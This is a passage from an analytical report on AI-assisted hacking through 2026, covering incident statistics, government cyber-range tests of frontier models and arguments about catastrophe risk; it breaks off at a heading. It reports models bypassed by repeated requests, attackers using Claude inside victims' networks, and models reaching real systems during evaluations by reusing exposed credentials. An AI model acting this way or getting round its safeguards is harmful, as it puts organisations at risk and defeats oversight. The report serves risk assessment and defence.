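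Some of the rise is probably real. During the same winter, Amazon and Gambit Security found attackers using AI inside victims' networks, and they did so through files the attackers had left exposed, independently of Anthropic's detection system. But those cases can't show how large the rise was. Anthropic could estimate it better by applying the same detection methods to random samples of accounts from both periods. Later figures will be harder to compare with these because Anthropic has used the study to improve its detection of the riskiest users.

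Anthropic also gave 11 months of this data to Verizon, an American telecoms company, for its 2026 report on data breaches. Anyone who cites the two publications as separate evidence that attackers use AI may be counting the same accounts twice. Verizon compiles its annual report from incidents that many organisations contribute, so its totals can change when the contributors change. Anthropic's data can't show how many of the breaches in Verizon's report involved AI, because a banned account may have had no victims or many.

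### Exploited zero-days

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, Otto reports, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This count is a closer measure of harm than the number of banned accounts, because it covers flaws that attackers used. It doesn't measure the number of victims, since a spy might use one zero-day against a single diplomat while a criminal uses another against thousands of companies.

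Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, which is in line with the 78 in 2024 and the record 100 in 2023. If there were 11 a month from January to July 2026 and 22 in August, the total had reached 99 by the end of August. On those figures, the monthly count was already above the 2025 average of 7.5 before August, although August's exceptional count makes the increase look steeper.

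Chance probably doesn't explain the whole August jump. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years. But these discoveries are not independent, because attackers often combine several flaws in one attack and a single investigation can reveal all of them. A few such investigations may account for some of the August total.

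Almost nothing is known about how much AI contributed to the increase. The criminals' exploit that Google attributed to AI in May might never have been used, so that flaw may not belong in a count of exploited zero-days. The hacktivist's WordPress exploit and the flaw that Chinese hackers allegedly found with Cairn are other possible cases of AI involvement. These cases are far too few to explain the rise, though investigators can easily miss AI's role when they have only the exploit.

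Defenders' use of AI could also have raised Google's count, even if attackers were no busier. A company that uses AI to search its records may notice an attack it would have missed in 2025.

Software makers are finding more flaws. The head of Britain's NCSC said in November that the project that maintains Linux, an operating system on which much of the internet runs, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. At that point experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Google's August figure of 22 does not necessarily contradict this, because it is small compared with the thousands of flaws that makers were fixing. The zero-day count also leaves out flaws that are already public, which account for most exploitation.

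### Britain's conflicting counts

Britain publishes several counts of cyber incidents, and they moved in different directions in 2026. The NCSC's totals cover years that end on 31 August.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

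The earlier figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and the later ones from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. If AI had caused a large increase in serious British incidents by August 2026, it should have been visible in these figures, unless something else was reducing such incidents. GTG-1002 and several of the groups in Anthropic's September report were already using agents during that year.

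The fall looks large partly because the previous year's total was exceptionally high. The year before that had only 89 nationally significant incidents, so the 2026 total was close to the older level. The total also depends on the NCSC's judgement about which incidents matter nationally. The period ended just before the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November, so these figures are not evidence for or against that warning.

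Constantin also reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote-access services. All four are familiar methods that an AI agent can use, but the figure does not measure how often AI was involved.

Two accounts of the same UK figure disagree about the period it covers. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, about three-quarters of them believed to be the work of state-linked attackers. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) assigns the 200 incidents to January to May alone, which would mean 40 a month rather than about 17. RUSI's version is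 probably right, because RUSI, a British defence think tank, hosted the speech in which the NCSC announced the figure. A reader who compared the five-month version with an earlier annual total would wrongly conclude that attacks had surged.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recorded 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September 2026, the most in any quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). The figures cover only incidents that organisations discover and report, but experts told Martin they were the best available measure of how many occur.

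The ICO's count of ransomware incidents fell over the same years, from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024, 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the record quarter's incidents went into an "other" category, so it is unclear what kind of attacks caused the rise or whether the attackers used AI.

Falling ransomware reports do not necessarily mean less extortion. GTG-2002 stole files and threatened to publish them but did not lock them, and it is unclear whether the ICO would count such a case as ransomware. The security firm Sophos counted more than 1,200 new victims named on gangs' websites in October 2026, a record and nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, called this count an "imperfect metric". The gangs choose whom to name, and they can exaggerate.

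Pilling attributed the surge mainly to three gangs and several smaller ones that appeared to be new. He listed established gangs' use of AI and attacks with agent frameworks among the causes of the wider threat, but did not estimate how much each contributed. New gangs can increase the number of victims without using AI, especially if experienced criminals join them from older groups.

One breach can also lead many organisations to file reports. Reported incidents at British charities and voluntary organisations rose from 79 to 145 in a single quarter. If 66 charities had stored their donors' details with the same hacked supplier, one intrusion could explain the whole increase. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility is one reason to check for shared suppliers before treating a rise in reports as a rise in attacks.

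The government's annual survey of cyber breaches avoids some of these problems because it also asks organisations about attacks they didn't report. *News Reaction* (2026), the security firm NCC Group's comment on the results published in April, says that headline breach levels "may have stabilised". However, the survey misses intrusions that organisations never noticed, and it came out before the record quarter and the autumn's attacks.

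### Japan and New Zealand

The largest recent jump was in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven.

AI is suspected in many of these breaches, and the timing roughly fits the spread of ARTEX, the free attack framework. But suspicion doesn't establish how many breaches involved AI, and reports to the regulator don't usually include the attacker's prompts. A hacked supplier with many customers, a campaign against one widely used product or a batch of late reports could also cause a sudden peak.

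The increase is still too large to dismiss. Even if half of the 830 reports had come from a single breach at a supplier, the rest would have arrived at nearly four times the spring rate. Data from later months should show whether the peak was temporary.

NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) similarly reports that New Zealand had its busiest quarter in two years between July and September 2026, with a significant increase in financial losses. Incidents rose in Britain at the same time, which is suggestive, but New Zealand's loss figures are too volatile to draw much from. NCSC NZ's *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* reports that losses fell by 75 per cent in one quarter, from $12.4 million to $3.2 million.

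Only 308 of the incident reports in that later quarter specified a loss, and the average was about $10,000. A single fraud of $9.2 million in the previous quarter would have been enough to explain the entire fall. Cyber losses are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events make up much of the total, so one quarter's rise or fall may reflect a handful of victims.

### Ransom payments and reported losses

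Financial totals leave out much of the harm from attacks, though they seem closer to it than incident counts do. Estimates of ransomware payments, for example, exclude what victims spend on investigating break-ins and securing their systems. Anthropic reported no payments to GTG-2002, so that campaign would add nothing to such an estimate, however much its victims spent. Total payments can also stay flat while attacks increase, for example if gangs extort twice as many companies but the share that pays falls by half and the average payment stays the same.

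The FBI's annual loss figures come from victims' complaints about many kinds of internet crime, and investment scams and payment fraud account for much more of the money than ransomware does. Reported losses could therefore rise by billions of dollars without any increase in intrusions. AI may well help scammers write to more people in better English, but sending money to a fake investment site does not involve an intrusion.

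Malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, or roughly $19.6 billion, according to British government research cited by Constantin. If AI-assisted intrusions caused 5 per cent of that, they would cost about $1 billion a year, and if they caused 50 per cent, nearly $10 billion. The evidence on AI use is too weak to choose between these figures. Either would be a serious loss, but a yearly total would not imply that any single incident had reached California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophe.

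### The largest confirmed harm

In one of Google and Mandiant's cases, an attacker used stolen AI keys to run up a bill of nearly $1 million. That is the largest loss with a published dollar figure among the AI-assisted intrusions that investigators have described in detail. It isn't clear that AI helped the attacker steal the keys, so this may not be an example of uplift.

A $1 million bill could ruin a small company, but California's threshold is $1 billion and OpenAI's is hundreds of billions of dollars.

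The largest actual loss is probably greater than $1 million, because no one has published a dollar estimate for the biggest known thefts. Gambit Security's disputed total for the Mexican government breach was 195 million taxpayer records. If each record led to $1 of fraud, investigation and repair costs, the loss would be $195 million. At $5 each, it would be $975 million, close to California's figure. Both per-record costs are invented, and much of the cost of stolen personal data might not qualify as loss of property under the law.

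Losses from recent attacks may also take time to emerge. Companies were still disclosing their losses from NotPetya months after the attack. Storm-0940's victims may not yet know what the group took in October 2026, and governments rarely estimate the monetary value of stolen secrets.

The detailed accounts of AI-assisted intrusions contain no confirmed deaths, injuries or physical damage. The intruders at Monterrey's water utility came closest to industrial equipment, but none of the passwords Claude tried on the server worked. GTG-2002 targeted healthcare providers and emergency services, where an interruption could have killed people. Anthropic reported that data was stolen, but did not report that care was interrupted. Deaths from a cyberattack can be hard to confirm, since a patient who dies after a delay in treatment might have died anyway, so the lack of confirmed deaths does not prove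 that none occurred.

Other attacks from the same period, with no known link to AI, did more measurable damage. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million (roughly $260 million) from an attack in 2025, which is about a quarter of California's threshold. That figure excludes its suppliers' losses, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to Britain's weak economic growth of 0.1 per cent in the third quarter of that year.

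Attackers also reached energy systems. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, cites a BBC report that an Iran-linked attack forced a small British power generator to shut down for four days. In December 2025 Russian intelligence attacked Poland's energy grid, according to the British government and the EU. The attack failed, but the NCSC said it could have cut power to 500,000 people.

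## Model performance in tests compared with use by attackers

By late 2026 the best AI models were doing more in tests than investigators had seen any attacker do with them. In November one model broke into a simulated company network that security specialists had designed to keep intruders out, and it succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Most known attackers were still using stolen passwords and familiar software flaws. If attackers are only slow to adopt the newest models, the published cases understate what they will do once they catch up. The gap may last longer if the tests leave out the hard parts of a real attack.

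### What a cyber range leaves out

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole attack without a person telling it what to do next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading AI models, uses ranges alongside shorter tasks that test one skill each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one of AISI's earlier ranges, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

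In a range modelled on Marlow Cold Storage, an agent could try 500 passwords in a minute without consequence. At the real company, the failed attempts might set off an alert, and someone might disconnect the payroll clerk's laptop. AISI's earlier ranges had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts and little of the security software that a careful company would run. They also contained deliberate weaknesses arranged in a chain, so there was always a route for a persistent agent to find. A model that completes such a range can plan and finish a long attack, but might not be able to do so unnoticed.

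### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports Anthropic's claim that the model could also turn such flaws into working exploits by itself. Because attackers would want both skills, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

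Outside evidence came from AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A few months earlier, an older Claude model had failed to log in to the industrial server at Monterrey's water utility.

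Other models soon matched some of these results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Today reports that on AISI's hardest single tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference too small to show that either was better. GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes to work out how one unfamiliar program functioned, a job that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. A guest commentary published by RUSI argued that capabilities like Mythos's would probably spread, and cited a Chinese security company's progress with its own system for finding flaws.

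The thousands of zero-days that Anthropic counted are harder to interpret than these test results, because the total doesn't show how many an older model would have found with the same money and effort, or how many would be useful to an attacker.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and placed it in the same class as Mythos. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

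### The Zero Energy results

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and planted no route for the models to find, so a model could only get through by a route they had missed.

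| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, roughly a third of the median time, and cost about $50. Headlines gave this fastest time as the model's time.

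Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. More importantly, all 12 attempts were on the same network. The model could break into Zero Energy almost every time, but it might do much worse against 12 different companies.

In AISI's ranges, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way before. GTG-1002's framework in 2025 relied overwhelmingly on existing hacking programs. An attacker whose agents can do original research would depend less on published tools and known flaws.

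A configuration mistake made the test easier by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. At Marlow, this would be like starting with a computer plugged into the office network but without anyone's password. The results are therefore better evidence about spreading through a network than about getting into one. Spreading took 55 of the 100 hours in the earlier example, so skill at this stage could save an attacker a lot of work. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the test.

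The network had automated security controls, but no staff were monitoring it or responding to attacks. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in and nobody to deceive. The models had no internet access. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Another set of tests suggests that the missing defenders matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 per cent. But it was barely better at avoiding detection, scoring 52 per cent against 51 per cent. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model's attacks on fully hardened targets did not succeed.

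OpenAI defines its "critical" cyber threshold partly in terms of hardened targets. A model reaches the threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the threshold. Irregular's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra had not, though "hardened" has no agreed meaning and Irregular may have set a higher standard.

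The low cost matters more, because attacks could be profitable even if most of them failed. In an earlier example, an attack on a company like Marlow brought in $6,000 on average. If $168 of model use were the only expense, a criminal would break even when about one attempt in 35 succeeded. But a real criminal would also have to get into the network, avoid detection by staff and get past the model's safeguards, and AISI's $168 figure covers none of that.

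### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result a "significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government-backed basic precautions called Cyber Essentials or a more detailed government framework. It expected such attacks to be detectable, which is consistent with Irregular's scores, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

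The NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to install fixes on the rest within hours, not days. It also thought that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. A company that had accepted the risk of an old server because few people could exploit it may need to reassess that risk.

### Why known attackers lag behind the tests

Part of the gap comes from the delay between a model's release and published reports of its misuse. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, while Anthropic's September report covers misuse only up to August. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case about two months after detecting it. Cases involving the newest models may not be published until well into 2027, even if attackers are already using them.

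Attackers also can't easily get the versions that AISI tested. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reserves its more permissive version for approved security professionals, whose use it still monitors. Developers have unreleased models too. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had used such models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

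Safeguards on the public models have improved but are not complete. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, attempts are not independent. Repeated ones can draw attention, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so later attempts may be harder.

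Many attackers may not need a better model. The FortiGate attacker got into more than 600 firewalls through weak passwords, and a model capable of original security research would have helped little at that stage. Even advanced models often use simple methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, and that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those incidents were test failures, not misuse, but they show that agents can get into real systems without advanced techniques.

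Habit and the doubts about agents' reliability that Microsoft reported in early 2026 probably also slow adoption. But attackers can adopt a tool quickly when it is free and easy to use, as they did with ARTEX.

Undetected use could account for some of the rest, especially where attackers run open-weight models. This explanation works better for spying than for sabotage, because spies can read a ministry's mail for years undetected, whereas customers would notice within days if Marlow's freezers stopped. Hidden AI use might explain why few cases of some kinds have been published, but people would notice widespread physical damage even if they didn't know AI was involved.

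### How far open-weight models trail

Restricted access and monitoring work only while a developer keeps control of its model. Once a developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, users can remove the safeguards and keep their copies for good. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore roughly indicates how long those protections can limit access to a given level of skill.

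AISI measured this lag in mid-2026. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the ranges, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open-weight models it tested in 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it used only a few ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled.

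Open-weight models were cheaper too. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well. The open-weight models' safeguards barely affected AISI's tests. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again a few times.

| Closed model | Released | Date of a comparable open-weight model if the lag is 4–7 months |
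|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, restricted | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March to June 2027 |

The first of these periods has already passed. AISI made its comparison too early to show whether any open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview, and warned that its measurement could not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump. The NCSC used a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and expected open-weight models to become comparable to the Astra models during 2027.

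Even a short lag can matter, because the best models are improving quickly. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate of the doubling time had been eight months. Newer models then beat even the faster projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can.

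That difference could determine whether an agent gets through a well-run bank's network. It would matter much less at Marlow if an old test website still had a programmer's password in its code, because a weaker model could find the password too. The lag may already do little to protect organisations with weak security.

### How the NCSC's earlier forecasts turned out

The NCSC has forecast AI's effect on hacking several times, which makes it possible to check its judgement. It uses a probability scale shared by British government analysts. In the version the government normally publishes, "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90, "likely" 55 to 75, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, and "unlikely" 25 to 35. An "unlikely" event should therefore happen roughly three times in ten, so a single occurrence does not prove the forecaster wrong.

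NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025.

| Forecast | Date | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks | January 2024 | Unclear; British incident counts moved both ways and AI's share is unknown |
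| The threat to 2025 would come from improved versions of existing methods | January 2024 | Right |
| AI would give minimal help, or none, with spreading through networks | January 2024 | Wrong by September 2025 |
| AI tools would highly likely reach a wider range of attackers | May 2025 | Right |
| AI's most significant effect would highly likely be on finding and exploiting flaws | May 2025 | Right about the models; less clear for attackers |
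| Fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely to 2027 | May 2025 | Not settled |

The NCSC's clearest error was about spreading through networks. It expected AI to give skilled groups minimal help with this and novices none. In September 2025, well within the forecast's two years, GTG-1002 used Claude to collect passwords and test where they worked. In January 2026, the FortiGate attacker, who had low to medium skill, asked a model for help in reaching more systems.

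The NCSC had also expected advanced uses of AI to require good training data, such as a state's private collection of malware. That would have favoured the richest governments. Instead, attackers gave ordinary commercial models standard hacking tools and let them run. The agency had, however, called it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread. It had also assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI, and advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

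Whether the NCSC's 2025 forecast about automation has failed depends on what counts as an "advanced" attack. In Google's exploit_agent case, the system found flaws and attacked them without anyone's approval, but it worked from published fixes and its targets seem to have been weakly defended. The Astra models carried out an advanced attack from start to finish, but in a test and from a favourable starting point. The NCSC had put the chance of fully automated advanced attacks at about three in ten, and models came close within 18 months. It had also warned that technical surprise was likely.

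### The forecast to 2028

In autumn 2026 the NCSC extended its outlook in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and considered China likely to be the best equipped to carry one out. In its announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

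News accounts give different probabilities. In Constantin's headline, AI malware is "likely" to hit British infrastructure by 2028, while Martin quotes the NCSC as describing AI-powered malware as "highly likely". If both refer to the same forecast, the change in wording raises the probability from 55–75 per cent to 80–90 per cent.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC judged AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. That is reassuring about criminals, but less so about governments that already want the ability to shut down an enemy's power or water. If "unlikely" has its technical meaning here, the NCSC put the chance of a fundamental change in goals at 25 to 35 per cent.

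The infrastructure forecast could come true without a disaster. AI-assisted intruders had already broken into the office network of Monterrey's water utility. A similar break-in at a British utility might count as an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure even if it didn't interrupt the water supply. An attack that cut off a city's water for a week would also satisfy the forecast.

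## Does the record point towards catastrophe? The arguments and replies

People who follow AI-assisted hacking mostly agree about what attackers have done with AI so far, but disagree about what it means for the risk of catastrophe. Some expect more of the theft, spying and extortion that already existed, while others think AI is removing the obstacles that have kept very large attacks rare.

Some organisations have published evidence for both views. In February 2026 Google said it had seen no state-backed group gain "breakthrough capabilities". Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving to the "industrial-scale application" of AI models. The two findings are compatible, because attackers can use AI far more without doing anything new with it. The dispute is about whether wider use of existing methods could lead to catastrophe.

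### The argument that AI has changed little

The more reassuring argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers who use AI still rely on stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws.
2. Ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of their attacks.
3. People still choose the targets and decide what to do with the results.
4. The confirmed damage is far below any published threshold for catastrophe.
5. So AI adds to ordinary crime and spying but leaves the risk of catastrophe roughly where it was.

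The security firm NCC Group comes close to this view. It wrote that AI can "slightly accelerate and slightly improve everything", and expected defenders to improve along with attackers. OpenAI's findings up to October 2025 also support this view. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, accepts that AI has not "invented new ways to attack us", as Martin reports, but draws a much more worrying conclusion.

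Familiar methods don't limit the damage an attack can do. Someone who gets into a company's network with a guessed password can wipe the same servers as someone who used a zero-day exploit. Human direction doesn't limit the damage either, since the person in charge may want to cause harm. In 2026, people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions that Anthropic found.

Precautions that would work are reassuring only if organisations take them. According to Martin, the NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that victims could have fixed with an available update but did not fix in time.

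The lack of catastrophic damage is the best evidence for this view because it concerns the effects of attacks rather than their methods. But the record covers only about three years, and attackers are known to have used AI agents inside victims' networks for less than half of that time.

### The argument that the danger is growing

The more worrying argument starts from changes in who can attack and how quickly:

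1. AI lets individuals and small groups carry out intrusions that used to need a team.
2. Attackers therefore depend less on skilled labour, which was scarce.
3. They can exploit a newly published flaw before many organisations have fixed it.
4. Agents can run more of an attack unattended, so the number of attacks depends less on the number of attackers.
5. So more people can reach more systems, including some whose failure would be catastrophic.

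Anthropic is the clearest advocate of the first two points. It argues that a shortage of working exploits and of people able to use them once limited the scale and impact of hacking. It now advises readers to assume that any motivated attacker can get the capabilities it describes. On speed, the NCSC warned in May 2025 that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

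Horne expects a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents and has warned executives about a time when "food isn't on shelves" and "lights aren't on". The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months. After GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in the British government's hardest test, the NCSC wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

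The cases from 2025 and 2026 support most of these premises, at least for weakly defended targets. But the premises are about the number, speed and cost of attacks, whereas the conclusion is about their severity. Anthropic thinks AI has cut attackers' costs and left the possible payoff largely unchanged. The argument still has to show that a greater number of ordinary attacks makes an extreme one more likely.

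### From more attacks to larger ones

More intrusions can make a very large loss more likely even if no single attack becomes more dangerous. Suppose each intrusion has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 billion in damage. With 10,000 intrusions a year, the chance of at least one such loss that year is about 1 per cent. With 100,000, it is nearly 10 per cent.

How much this matters depends on how common extreme losses are compared with ordinary ones. People's heights cluster around an average, so measuring ten times as many people won't turn up anyone twice as tall. Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, and researchers often describe their largest values with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

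(*u* / *x*)^α,

where *u* is the smallest loss the rule covers and α is a number estimated from past losses. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. If α is 2, it is a hundredth as likely. A lower α therefore means that extreme losses are more common.

Among *N* losses, the expected number above *x* is *N* × (*u* / *x*)^α. The largest loss is typically near the value of *x* at which this expected number equals one, which is *u* × *N*^(1/α). Ten times as many attacks therefore multiply the typical largest loss by 10^(1/α).

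| α | Effect of ten times the attacks on the typical largest loss | A typical largest loss of $50 million becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 3.2 | $158 million |
| 1.5 | × 4.6 | $232 million |
| 1 | × 10 | $500 million |
| 0.7 | × 27 | $1.3 billion |

The value of 0.7 comes from real breaches. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost personal records between 2000 and 2008. For incidents involving more than about 70,000 records, they estimated α at 0.7, give or take 0.1. That range matters because ten times as many breaches would make the largest one about 18 times as large if α were 0.8, and about 46 times as large if it were 0.6.

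These figures count records, and the cost of a breach rises more slowly than the number of records. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) uses a cost model in its forecasts which implies that a breach with ten times the records costs a little under six times as much. If that model is right, ten times as many breaches would multiply the typical largest cost by about 12 instead of 27. The model is based on private data that outsiders can't check, so the adjustment is rough.

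Edwards and colleagues also found that a different curve, the log-normal, fits breaches of all sizes. Under this curve, the largest breach still grows with the number of breaches, but each further tenfold increase has less effect. With their estimates for malicious breaches, going from 100 breaches to 1,000 multiplies the typical size of the largest by about 12, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by about 8. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference at the scale of the breaches they studied, but it matters much more for events far larger than any on record, which are the ones OpenAI would count as catastrophes.

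### What the calculation assumes

The calculation holds only if the extra attacks are as likely as earlier ones to have an extreme result. Maillart and Sornette provide some historical support for this. The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 while the proportions of small and large ones barely changed, so the number of very large breaches rose too. None of these breaches involved AI agents.

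It also assumes that losses have no upper limit, or at least none that attackers are close to reaching. But a company can't lose more customer records than it holds, so the power law can predict losses larger than the target could suffer.

The data also concern stolen records, so they provide little evidence about power cuts, spoiled food or deaths. A thief can copy a million records almost as easily as a thousand, but someone who wants to damage a thousand factories may have to learn how each one works. Physical damage might follow a power law with a much higher α, or no power law at all.

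Edwards and colleagues' main result seems at first to contradict the argument. They analysed 2,253 American breaches disclosed between 2005 and September 2015 and found no growth in size or frequency, either overall or among breaches of 500,000 records or more. Many security firms had reported alarming increases during those years.

Heavy tails explain much of the difference. The security firm Symantec, for example, reported that the number of exposed records had risen by 493 per cent in 2013. One breach first thought to involve 200 million records turned out to involve 3.1 million, which reduced the rise to 282 per cent. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no underlying trend, a rise of at least 282 per cent still appeared in about 18 per cent of year-to-year comparisons, and the number of breaches rose by 62 per cent or more in 14 per cent. A record year can therefore occur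 by chance, which is a reason for caution about the records that several countries reported in 2026.

But the study doesn't refute the heavy-tail argument, which implies larger breaches only when there are more breaches overall. Since the frequency stayed flat, there was no reason under that argument to expect the largest breaches to grow, beyond the growth that comes from waiting longer. Both studies are consistent with a stable mix of small and large breaches, in which the number of breaches determines how bad the worst one is likely to be.

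Attackers' tools improved a great deal in those ten years, but breaches did not get worse. Schneier, in *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that this might be explained by the Red Queen hypothesis, the idea from biology that competing species must keep adapting just to hold their positions. If defenders again keep pace, AI could change hacking greatly without making its results much worse.

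The study is limited to breaches that became public, and surveys of security staff suggest that organisations report well under half of all incidents. Two large breaches came to light in 2015, at the health insurer Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison. The study's model also gave only about a 1 per cent chance of two breaches that large in the same year, and the study could not establish whether that was bad luck or the beginning of a change.

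### Small targets and large suppliers

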